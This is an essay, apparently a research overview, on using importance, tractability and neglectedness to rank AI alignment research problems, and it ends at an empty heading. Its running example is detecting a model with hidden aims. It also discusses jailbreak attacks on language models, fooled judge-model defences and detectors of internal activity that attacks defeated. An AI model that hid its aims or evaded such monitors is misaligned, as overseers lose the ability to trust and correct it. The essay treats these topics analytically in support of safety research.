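# Importance, Tractability and Neglectedness in the Choice of Alignment Research Problems

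## What importance, tractability and neglectedness mean, and why they multiply

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework is a method for comparing problems by how much good one more person or one more dollar would do on each. Philanthropic funders and careers advisers developed it to choose between whole causes, such as malaria and nuclear war. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also use it to choose which research question to take up next. An alignment problem here means a single question or area, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

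Importance is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability is how much progress more effort would bring, and neglectedness is how little effort already goes into it. The product of the three is an estimate of marginal value, the good done by one more unit of effort.

### From a checklist to a formula

The framework began as a way for funders to choose causes. In Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell Labs update and priority causes* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed listing every cause a funder might take up and choosing among them by potential impact and by how much other philanthropists had underinvested. Karnofsky used the three criteria in May 2014 to compare fields of American policy in GiveWell's *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas*. Importance meant the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large policy victory, tractability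 meant the prospects of winning one, and crowdedness meant how much of the existing advocacy already pushed for the same goals.

Karnofsky favoured causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and did relatively well on the others, rather than multiplying the criteria together. GiveWell could tell an enormously important area from a reasonably important one, but claimed little precision beyond that. Karnofsky also warned that the criteria overlap. Judging importance requires some idea of which victories are possible, and gaps in the existing effort are a reason to hope that a newcomer will change things.

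GiveWell's project became Open Philanthropy, which now operates as Coefficient Giving and still uses the three criteria. According to its *Strategic Cause Selection*, over the past decade the funder has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth.

A checklist cannot rank two causes if one is bigger and the other less crowded, as the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts observes of the informal version. Weighing a gain on one criterion against a loss on another requires common units, which Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute provided in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Cotton-Barratt considered a funder who can spend a dollar on a research problem now or hold it for a year. Spending it now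 raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is everything spent so far and k is a constant. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the expected benefit of spending the dollar now is kB/z. B corresponds to scale, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three criteria and took the match as some evidence that they are robust. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 1/z follows from the assumption about how chances of success fall as spending grows.

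80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, built its scoring system on this version, calling the three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. An earlier edition scored solvability qualitatively. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a rewrite replaced that score with the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve.

### Three ratios and what is left when they cancel

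In the formal version each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
- neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ one extra researcher

Multiply them and "share of the problem solved" cancels, then "percentage increase in effort" cancels. What remains is good done per extra researcher. With V for value, X for the share solved and W for the effort so far, the same thing in derivatives is

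dV/dW = (dV/dX) × (dX ÷ (dW/W)) × (1/W)

The last term is why neglectedness is one divided by the effort already going into a problem. One person joining 50 others increases that effort by 2%, while one joining 500 increases it by 0.2%.

In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) called this factorisation "mathematically trivial" but defended it because the factors are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Multiplication also matches the intuition that a problem with a very low value on one factor is a poor choice, however well it does on the others. Cotton-Barratt gives two examples. Spending an hour helping a bee is easy and nobody else is doing it, but it fails on scale. A perpetual motion machine would be wonderful and almost nobody is working on one, but it fails on tractability.

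Since the formula is an identity, it holds for any curve relating effort to progress, including one with an abrupt change. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) describes the formula alone as assumption-free and therefore uninformative about the prospects of future work. Someone who knows all three values at the present margin already knows the marginal value. The identity can't be used to work out tractability from other information, or to predict what the hundredth newcomer will achieve.

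### The logarithmic assumption

Using the identity to make estimates requires an assumption about how progress depends on total effort. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort yields the same expected progress. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then solves as much of a problem as going from 100 to 200. In symbols, X = a log W, where X is expected progress, W is total effort, and the constant a is tractability, which stays the same however many people have joined. Only the neglectedness term accounts for diminishing returns. If two problems have the same importance and tractability but one receives ten times the effort, that one offers a newcomer a tenth of the value.

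80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* says that logarithmic returns are the most plausible for broad areas, though returns might diminish faster or slightly slower. One argument for logarithmic returns starts from the fact that we don't know how hard a problem is.

Some jobs do not work this way. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of paying people to haul away a huge pile of rubbish, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Suppose the pile holds 100 loads and a day's work removes one. After 10 days, doubling the effort clears another 10% of the pile; after 40 days, doubling it clears another 40%. Tractability has risen fourfold and neglectedness has fallen fourfold, but the next day's work still removes 1% of the original pile. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The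 Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, make the same point algebraically and find it somewhat counter-intuitive that tractability should grow with the work already done.

In the rubbish example, it is better to use absolute tractability, the share of the problem that one extra unit of effort solves. Absolute tractability equals tractability times neglectedness, and here it stays at 1% a day until the yard is clear. Marginal value is then importance times absolute tractability, which can be calculated without knowing how many days have already been worked.

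### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, solving alignment problem A would reduce the risk of human extinction by 2 percentage points, doubling the effort on it would solve 10% of it, and 50 people work on it. Solving problem B would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, doubling the effort on it would solve 5% of it, and 500 people work on it.

| | Problem A | Problem B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
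| Importance (risk removed by a full solution) | 2 points | 5 points | 0.4 |
| Tractability (share solved by a doubling) | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Neglectedness (one ÷ people at work) | 1/50 | 1/500 | 10 |
| Product (risk removed per extra researcher) | 0.004 points | 0.0005 points | 8 |

One more researcher does about eight times more good on A, even though B matters more. Most of the advantage comes from the headcount.

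The product in the last row is an average, the yield of a whole doubling divided by the 50 or 500 newcomers it requires. Under logarithmic returns, the first newcomer contributes about 1.44 times that average, so the 51st person on A removes nearly 0.006 points. The factor is almost the same for B, so the comparison between A and B still holds.

How long A's advantage lasts depends on the shape of the returns curve. With logarithmic returns, the value of joining A falls as people join, and it equals the value of joining B when A has 400 researchers. If both problems were like the rubbish pile, joining A would stay eight times as valuable as joining B until somebody finished A. A funder deciding where to send the next 500 people has to take this difference into account, though a lone researcher can ignore it.

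80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* does the same calculation on logarithmic scales, where two points stand for a factor of ten. The scores are added, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Interpolating between the rows of its rubrics gives A about 14.6 for scale, 6 for solvability and 8.6 for neglectedness, a total of 29.2, while B gets 27.4. The gap of 1.8 points corresponds to the same factor of eight. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap is 4 points or more, a hundredfold difference, and regards 3 or less as closer to a toss-up, so by that standard the choice between A and B is still open.

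### Two other ways to divide it up

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, objected that the formal version defeats its own purpose. People use the framework when they cannot estimate marginal value directly, but the formal version requires them to estimate what share of a problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and how much effort that percentage represents. Anyone who can do both has already estimated marginal value. The charity's research team therefore redefined tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra unit of effort, or absolute tractability. It treated neglectedness as one of several factors that affect tractability, along with political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem, and how much coordination a solution needs.

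An analyst following this version first compares problems by importance relative to the effort they already receive, then asks whether the remaining factors differ enough between problems to overturn that order. The analyst does not multiply the factors at the end, and the rankings are coarse. Founders Pledge considered coarse rankings honest, given how little the analyst knows at that stage. The method still relies on diminishing returns, because its first step favors problems that few people work on.

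One practical argument for the original split is that few people have any sense of what share of AI safety another $1,000 would solve. Many would guess at the effect of doubling the field, and someone else can check the headcount separately. Both guesses do seem to rest on the same hidden judgement about how much work a solution would take. But how well people make that judgement can depend on the wording of the question, and a doubling is at least large enough to picture.

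MacAskill and colleagues raised a different concern, that a low headcount is a reason for more work only where returns diminish. They split absolute tractability into the overall ease of the problem and a factor they call leverage. Overall ease is the full solution divided by all the work it requires. Leverage is the ease of progress now divided by overall ease. For the rubbish pile, leverage is always 1, since the last load is as easy as the first. Suppose instead that problem A started with one researcher and that ten doublings will finish it, so that a solution takes 1,024 researchers. Leverage is then about 3 with 50 people at work and about 0.4 with 400. The measure also works for constant and increasing returns, but it requires a figure for the total work needed, which is usually unknown in research.

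The word "leverage" has caused some confusion. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* uses it as MacAskill's name for absolute tractability, but in the 2022 paper leverage is a pure ratio, which can be high even when a problem is so hard that one more person makes hardly any progress on it.

### From causes to research questions

80,000 Hours recommends the same three questions for comparing projects within an area, such as research into malaria or HIV. The algebra is the same, but the estimates that go into it are worse.

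The first difficulty is deciding where one problem ends and another begins. Most people agree roughly on what counts as malaria, but the line between detecting deception in a model and understanding its internal workings is largely a matter of taste. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* showed how much this choice can change the factors. If alignment will be solved after 20 years of work, today's work contributes both to "solve alignment" and to "solve the part that will be done by tomorrow". The work takes the same effort and has the same value under either description. The second problem is far less important, so it must be far more tractable. Either description is fine as long as every factor refers to the same problem. If an analyst gives A the importance of the whole area but counts only the 10 people who work on one part of it, A's estimated value rises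 fivefold. 80,000 Hours adds that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones anyway, which makes it unfair to compare a hand-picked question with an entire field.

A derivative is also a less reliable guide when few people work on a question. One more worker in a cause with 10,000 raises the total by only a hundredth of a percent, but one more researcher on a question with three raises it by a third. The result then depends on a long stretch of the returns curve, on who the newcomer is, and on whether the count of three missed somebody. 80,000 Hours also notes that returns may increase when fewer than 100 people work on an issue, and many alignment questions have fewer. Where the goal is a one-off solution, such as a malaria vaccine, it counts effort over the whole history of the research. The 50 and 500 in the example therefore stand for accumulated work.

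Research questions also depend on one another more than causes do. Progress against malaria barely changes the value of work on nuclear war, but a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal activity would change the value of work on many other alignment questions. When we multiply the three factors for one question, we treat the state of all the others as fixed.

Finally, it is easy to score an approach as if it were a problem. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* treats "causes" and "interventions" as other words for problems and solutions, and Effective Altruism Concepts reports a 2016 complaint by Michael Dickens that people sometimes misuse the framework to select interventions when it suits only the choice of focus areas. This mistake is easy to make in alignment because research areas are often named after techniques. For example, training a small classifier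 on a model's internal activity is one approach to the problem of detecting concealed aims. Four people may work on the classifier while 200 work on detection by other means. Someone who multiplies the importance of detection by the neglectedness of the classifier will overrate the opportunity, because they have not counted the other 200 people working on the problem.

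## Estimating the importance of an alignment problem

The comparison of problems A and B took it as given that solving A would reduce the risk of human extinction by 2 percentage points. Nobody can look such a number up, but it breaks down into four estimates that people can argue about separately:

- the chance that the failure occurs if nobody solves the problem
- the harm if it does occur
- the share of that harm a full solution would remove
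- the chance that developers adopt the solution

Importance is the product of the four.

### Working through the chain

Suppose problem A is how to detect a model that hides its aims, and the failure is that a company deploys a powerful model with harmful hidden aims. Give that a 20% chance, and suppose it would lead to extinction a quarter of the time. A full solution would remove 80% of the danger, since some companies would run the test too late, and there is an even chance that developers use it at all. These numbers are invented, but they produce the 2 points:

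0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.02

Halving any one of the four factors halves the result, so all four carry equal weight in the calculation. However, some of the estimates could be further off than others.

| Estimate | Best guess | Plausible range | Importance across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the failure | 20% | 2–50% | 0.2–5 points |
| Harm (chance of extinction) | 25% | 10–50% | 0.8–4 points |
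| Share of harm removed | 80% | 40–95% | 1–2.4 points |
| Chance of adoption | 50% | 20–90% | 0.8–3.6 points |

With these ranges, the chance of the failure affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 25 between the lowest and highest values. The share of harm removed affects it least, partly because a share that starts at 80% can increase by at most a quarter, to 100%.

If two research questions are about the same failure, its probability and harm are the same for both, so a researcher can rank the questions without estimating that probability or harm, even if one of these is the most uncertain estimate. The ranking then depends on how much of the harm each solution would remove and on whether anyone would use it.

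Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the developers who adopt a safety method may be the ones who need it least. Suppose one of two companies will build the powerful model, with equal probability. The careful company has a 4% chance of deploying a model with hidden aims and would certainly use the detector. The careless one has a 36% chance and would never use it. The average risk is still 20% and the average chance of adoption is still 50%, so the chain still gives 2 points. But the detector would help only the careful company, so its true importance is 0.4 points.

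Researchers have some influence over whether developers adopt their methods. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) expect future developers to choose safety features by weighing costs against benefits, so research that makes a feature cheaper makes developers more likely to include it. They cite a US Department of Defense report estimating that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. A method that arrives late costs more to add and sometimes cannot be added.

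According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current methods for keeping hazardous capabilities out of models are not always reliable or competitive in practice, and making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge sacrifices some of its good uses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, since developers could simply not build the AI. Its approach is meant to achieve safety without unduly giving up the benefits. In the example, a cheaper detector that removed only 60% of the danger but had a 90% chance of adoption would be worth 2.7 points, more than the better detector that half of developers ignore.

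Each chain covers one failure, but many alignment problems are relevant to several. Hendrycks and Mazeika define importance as the amount of risk reduced "assuming substantial progress", and rate a problem higher if it affects many routes to catastrophe. Their running example is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs or behaviour unlike any seen before. It could help catch misuse, unexpected new abilities, models that exploit flaws in their objectives, and possibly deception. The analyst needs a separate chain for each of these, and adds up the results without counting the same averted catastrophe twice.

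Hendrycks and Mazeika would also object to relying on chains alone. They argue that demanding a direct link between a piece of research and a specific failure assumes that accidents have a single root cause. Accidents in complex systems usually have many causes, including a weak safety culture, competitive pressure and an understaffed safety team. Research that improves those conditions can matter a great deal without fitting neatly into any chain. An analyst can still guess at its effect on each of the four estimates, but the guesses will be rougher.

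### Hard upper limits

The chain describes a full solution to a problem, but researchers work on particular approaches, and an approach may be unable to solve the whole problem however much funding it gets. Suppose the classifier trained on a model's internal activity can only recognise hidden aims that leave a simple trace in that activity, and that 30% of the danger comes from such cases. Replacing 80% with 30% in the chain lowers importance from 2 points to 0.75.

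The same is true of alignment research as a whole. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for AI safety. A perfectly obedient model would still do harm if its user wanted it to, so it would be a mistake to credit technical work with removing all the risk from AI.

The usual remedy is to narrow the problem to the part the approach can address, and to estimate importance and tractability for that part alone. Keeping the original problem and lowering tractability gives the same answer, but that adjustment is easier to forget, because people tend to assume that doubling the resources spent on almost any problem would solve a sizeable share of it. Making both adjustments would penalise the approach twice. When it is very unclear how much of the problem the approach can address, it may be simpler to skip the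 three factors and estimate directly what a specific project would achieve.

The estimate also stops holding once the work reaches its limit. If every doubling of effort on the classifier removed another 10% of the danger, it would reach its limit after three doublings. A fourth would achieve nothing, so a funder who multiplied the budget by sixteen would waste half of the enlarged budget.

Often nobody knows where the limit is. If the classifier's limit is equally likely to be 0% or 60% of the danger, the expected limit is again 30%. A short experiment that tells the two cases apart might then be worth more than a year spent improving the classifier.

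### When solving a problem does harm

The estimates so far have all been positive, but safety research can also increase risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika call one cause a capabilities externality, a gain in a model's general ability that is a side effect of safety work. They consider the effect of such gains on safety mixed, because a more intelligent model may avoid mistakes but may also be more destructive. Raising a safety score by making the model smarter therefore does not clearly improve safety.

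One of their examples is truthfulness, which combines accuracy (being right about the world), calibration (being as confident as the evidence allows) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents as true). Improving accuracy improves general ability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. Another example is training models on what users prefer, which partly amounts to making models smarter because users prefer smarter models.

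They therefore want safety research to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. They recommend measuring a method's effect on both its safety goal and general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images, and they advise cautious researchers to look for methods that leave general ability almost unchanged. Their plot of image classifiers shows that better classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without improving classification.

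*Safetywashing* (2024) applied a similar test to the benchmarks the field uses to measure safety. Around half of them, including benchmarks for alignment, truthfulness and the oversight of advanced models, closely tracked general capabilities and training compute. Calibration and bias showed only weak links. This is good evidence that a rising safety score may only reflect a more capable model. It is weaker evidence of harmful side effects, because a correlation across models does not show whether a particular safety project made any of them more capable. It may only mean that the score would have risen without the project.

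Measuring only general ability also misses some side effects of safety research. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, helps developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. An interpretability method could speed up the field even if it changed no benchmark scores at publication.

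### How large the side effects are

Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, thinks people overrate this danger. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and critics blame it for making chatbots profitable. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) replied that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so any speedup they cause should be small. Christiano made a "wild" guess that their own work between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Christiano argued that, in return, researchers got a basic method working, which they needed before they could study how it fails.

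A simple calculation shows which assumptions the dispute depends on. Suppose safety researchers are 10% of all AI researchers, and their work speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as it would if they worked on capabilities directly. Each month, they add about 1% of a month's progress in capabilities. Suppose also that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The side effects then cancel 10% of the benefit of safety research. If safety work sped up capabilities as much as capabilities research does, the side effects would cancel the whole benefit. These are averages for a whole field, and a single project could be far better or worse.

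In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture objected to Christiano's reasoning. They argued that small early advances compound into large later ones, and that the accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own as trivial. A commenter replied to the first point that if capabilities grow exponentially, a one-off advance brings later milestones forward only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. For example, if capabilities double every year, a 1% gain brings every later milestone forward by about five days, no matter when the gain is made.

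The commenter is right about that model, but an advance can also change the rate of growth, for example by attracting investors. Critics say RLHF did this through ChatGPT, which drew enormous sums into AI. Christiano attributes much of ChatGPT's impact to how OpenAI released it and to how badly the public had underestimated existing models, a mistake that people would soon have corrected anyway. So the size of the side effect depends largely on what would have happened otherwise, and benchmarks can't measure that.

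### Safety work that needs capable models

A different defence of advancing capabilities is that some safety work is impossible without capable models. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* makes the case that researchers are better placed to work on alignment now that they understand deep learning than they were before the technique took off. Some now study language models because they expect the lessons to carry over to more powerful systems.

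Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of important and neglected safety problems don't need better models, and that advancing capabilities is obviously not neglected. Safety researchers can let the rest of the field build more capable models and study them when they arrive. This seems right for individual researchers. Most of the easy experiments on next year's models will still be easy next year, so the gain from building those models sooner is smaller than it looks to whoever would run the experiments first.

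Hurrying also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a doubling in the speed of AI development. Models at each level of ability would then be in use for half as long before better ones replaced them, so researchers would have half as long to use them for safety research. Unless more people or money went into safety to compensate, the field would reach each level of ability having made less progress on safety.

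Some researchers propose the narrower approach of speeding up only the abilities that alignment research needs most, such as philosophical reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* gives reasons to doubt that anyone can separate these abilities from the rest. Current models are unreliable on questions without a checkable answer, and that weakness also holds back capabilities research. Skill wouldn't be enough either, because developers would also have to trust a model before handing alignment research over to it. The post acknowledges that examples of a narrow ability improving without a broader mechanism behind it would be evidence that such separation is possible.

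### Scoring the downside separately

Safety research can also do harm by persuading people to deploy a dangerous system. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that this can happen with problems that company leaders and policymakers already understand. If leaders won't deploy a model until such a problem is solved, solving it mainly leads them to deploy it sooner, while the problems they don't understand remain unsolved.

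Suppose the detector catches 80% of models with hidden aims, and leaders deploy whatever passes. A dangerous model then gets through 20% of the time. If leaders without a detector would have deployed the dangerous model half the time, the detector cuts the risk from 50% to 20%. If they would have deployed it only 10% of the time, the detector doubles the risk. The detector therefore reduces risk only if leaders without it would deploy dangerous models more often than it misses them. People who expect companies to deploy regardless of known problems will worry little that the detector could increase risk.

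Importance, tractability and neglectedness are all scored as positive numbers, so their product can't show that a project might do harm. One suggestion is to add a fourth entry for how uncertain it is whether a project would help or harm, and how bad the outcome could be if it goes wrong. This entry would count against research that trains models on signals from a person's brain, for example, because a model might learn to manipulate the signals.

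It is less obvious how to use the extra score. Suppose one project is certain to remove 1 percentage point of extinction risk, and another is equally likely to remove 6 points or add 4. Both remove 1 point in expectation, and an even chance of two extinction risks is equivalent to a single risk halfway between them. Marking the second project down for its spread would therefore count the bad outcome twice. A separate score is more useful as a reminder to include the downside, which researchers tend to leave out of their estimates. It also helps them see what to investigate before starting. If a small study could reveal whether the second project would help or harm, and the researcher would drop it in the bad case, its expected value would rise from 1 point to 3.

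### Nines of reliability

The importance of a problem also depends on how much it helps to improve a solution that already works most of the time. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A success probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that each additional nine cuts the probability of permanent failure tenfold and makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. They conclude that adding nines "does not suffer steeply diminishing returns". They acknowledge assuming that catastrophe occurs at random at a constant rate.

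Taking the reliability figure as the chance of getting through a century gives the following.

| Chance of surviving a century | Risk per century | Risk removed by the last step | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | – | about 950 years |
| 99% | 1% | 9 points | about 9,950 years |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | about 99,950 years |

The tenfold claim is roughly correct. But the second nine removes 9 percentage points of risk per century, and the third removes only 0.9. Returns therefore diminish steeply for someone who cares about surviving this century, even if each nine takes the same effort. They increase for someone who values every future century equally, because the third nine adds about 90,000 years and the second only 9,000.

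The longer view depends on the improvement lasting and on other dangers being small. If the danger from AI is confined to one century, after which humanity is either gone or safe, the third nine adds less than 1% to the expected length of the future. If the danger continues but everything else adds a 1% risk per century, the second nine raises expected survival from about 870 years to 5,000, and the third raises it to 9,100, which is less than double.

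Extra nines matter a great deal within a single century in one case, when the reliability figure describes one action and a model takes many independent actions that must all succeed. With 1,000 such actions, 99% reliability means almost certain failure. The chance that all of them succeed is 37% at 99.9% reliability and 90% at 99.99%. The fourth nine raises that chance by more than the third does, while the fifth adds only another 9 points. A reliability figure is therefore of little use in estimating importance unless the analyst knows whether it refers to an action, a model or a century.

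## Estimating tractability from evidence

The comparison of problems A and B assumed that doubling the effort would solve 10% of one and 5% of the other. Nobody can observe such figures until the effort has doubled, so researchers guess them from signs, each of which carries some information but can mislead. They ask whether anyone has a plan of attack, whether benchmark scores are rising, how much past effort has achieved, how similar problems turned out, and what small pilot studies find.

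### Plans of attack

The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He refused to call them important problems because "we do not have an attack". In the framework's terms, they are important but intractable. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* lists the lack of a plan as one of the few reasons a problem can be far less tractable than usual. A teleportation researcher could at best study some branch of physics that might one day suggest a theory, and this is unlikely to work.

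In a 2022 overview of open safety problems, Hendrycks and a co-author gave transparency, or interpretability, the lowest of three tractability ratings. The area had never found a solid approach, and its researchers had failed to meet goals they set themselves, such as finding functions that someone else had hidden in a model. The overview gave the middle rating to training models not to gather more power than they need, even though hardly anyone had tried it. One reason was that nobody had yet obtained the easy results.

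If many capable people have looked for a plan to solve a problem and failed, that is strong evidence that the problem is hard, but an untouched problem may lack a plan only because nobody has tried to make one. The two cases can look alike from outside. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* pointed out that extreme neglect can itself be a sign of a hidden barrier. Talking to people who considered the problem and left is probably the easiest way to tell which case it is.

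Having a plan doesn't prove that a problem is tractable, because the plan may address a different problem. For example, a developer can list every known way of tricking a chatbot and train the chatbot to resist all of them. Each step is clear, but the plan doesn't cover tricks that nobody has invented yet.

### Benchmarks and adversarial robustness

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable, and attract large research communities. A rising score shows that effort is producing progress on whatever the benchmark measures. The history of adversarial robustness, the defence of models against inputs built to fool them, shows that such progress can differ greatly from progress on the problem itself.

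Much of the early work on adversarial robustness concerned image classifiers. In a common version of the problem, an attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The problem is unusually well defined, since everyone agrees on what counts as a success and an automatic search that follows the model's gradients finds strong attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) reported that attackers could often reduce the accuracy of classifiers that outperformed people to that of random guessing. Three years later, Hendrycks and a co-author gave the problem the highest rating for importance, the lowest for neglectedness and the middle one for tractability, because the research was progressing, but slowly. At that time, no model matched human robustness even on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits.

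Research on adversarial examples for image classifiers had plenty of researchers, ready-made tasks and a metric to improve. Yet in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including leading researchers Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, report that making classifiers robust to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade. They partly blame weak evaluation, since a new defence can do well against existing attacks and still fail once someone designs an attack for it.

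They consider the situation worse for language models. There is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and no limit on what an attacker may type. Gradient search works poorly on text, so the strongest attacks still come from people. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence built around a similar judge can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that both models miss. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can be sure that two papers tested the same version.

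Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack and that layered defences have protected users. They consider this average-case progress and argue that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Both can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that better training cuts the share of attempted attacks that succeed from 40% to 5%, an eightfold improvement on a benchmark. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts still has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with almost 100% before.

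The tractability score therefore depends on which problem the analyst is assessing. Protecting ordinary users from harmful answers looks fairly tractable, but stopping a determined attacker does not. Years of rising benchmark scores are weak evidence that stopping such attackers is getting easier.

Rando and colleagues also present an argument against their own view, that progress may look slow because researchers moved from an artificial problem to the real one, which was always this hard. They advise anyone seeking scientific understanding to return to small, formal sub-problems, because a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving vaguer ones. Progress would then be easier to measure, but solving a sub-problem helps only to the extent that it resembles the real danger.

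### Past progress and similar problems

A field's yearly rate of progress is weak evidence of its tractability unless we also know how much effort went into it. Hendrycks and a co-author thought anomaly detection was advancing even more slowly than adversarial robustness, but noted that it was a smaller field. The most cited anomaly detection paper had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while one robustness paper had more than 10,000. If far fewer people worked on anomaly detection, it could be the more tractable of the two.

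A problem's tractability score is the fraction solved each year multiplied by the number of years that accumulated effort takes to double. A field that solves 2% of its problem each year, and whose effort doubles every three years, has a tractability of about 6%. If its effort doubles every ten years, the same yearly progress implies 20%. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* applies this reasoning to mathematics. Mathematicians have historically proved a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while their numbers grew exponentially, which suggests that each doubling of effort achieved about as much as the last.

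A long record of failure should lower the estimate of tractability, but people disagree about how much. One commenter on the same article imagined a student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. It would take strong evidence, the commenter thought, to put the chance of success in the next 100 hours below 3%, because the student might still find a trick. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable if the student had tried every tool they knew and couldn't learn new ones. Research fields do acquire new tools, so 3% seems the better starting point for them.

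The rate also depends on how performance is measured. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 20 AI models and 24 human experts choose machine-learning experiments, which a separate AI agent coded and ran. The best models' performance has doubled every 3 months since December 2025 if measured by how little computing time they need to match an expert's score. If measured by their final scores, it has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, and the rate has not increased.

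Extending a curve is risky even when the measure stays fixed. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether three language models and a specialised curve-forecasting model could predict the rest of a machine-learning run from its early part. Across eight sets of runs, none of them beat the assumption that the best score so far wouldn't change. When the score had stopped rising, the language models still predicted gains. These were single runs rather than research fields, but people looking at a plateau are probably prone to the same optimism.

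When a field has too little history, analysts look for a similar problem that somebody has solved, but the similarity can be superficial. Machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of one data point from a model, and exact solutions exist. Developers of language models use the same term for removing a whole subject, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping related biology. Rando and colleagues describe this task as much harder, and difficult even to define. The language models in *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) made a comparable mistake when they predicted the results of training neural networks. They did far better than chance, but often kept the same top choice when a change of dataset should have reversed the order.

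A failure on a similar problem can be as informative as a success. Some researchers hope to catch harmful behaviour by looking for signs of it in a model's internal activity. Rando and colleagues point out that detectors of this kind also caught adversarial images until new attacks defeated them.

### Pilot studies

The most direct evidence of tractability comes from trying a small version of the work. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) studied an AI research agent that could propose far more ideas than it could run. Without guidance, the agent averaged 0.684 on a benchmark of machine-learning research. The score rose to 0.711 when a language model chose among the candidates by reading them. Letting the model also run small pilot experiments added a smaller gain, bringing the score to 0.729.

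*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) examined how informative individual pilot experiments are. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 pilots, each with a threshold that the result had to pass. Separate agents attempted all of them, with at most 45 minutes each on one graphics processor. Three AI models, including two of the six that made the proposals, judged the results. Half of the sound pilots that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, while a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive.

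Whether a pilot passes also depends on the threshold set in its proposal. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. The models also tended to favour safe experiments. The one they ranked first passed 47% of the time, and the one they ranked last passed 29%. A high pass rate in a research area may therefore mean only that people there choose easy pilots, so the size of the effect is a better guide to tractability.

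Even a convincing pilot study tests only the first part of a problem, which is usually the easiest. A detector that works on a small model after an afternoon of training may fail on a large model that has learned to evade it.

### How well people foresee what will work

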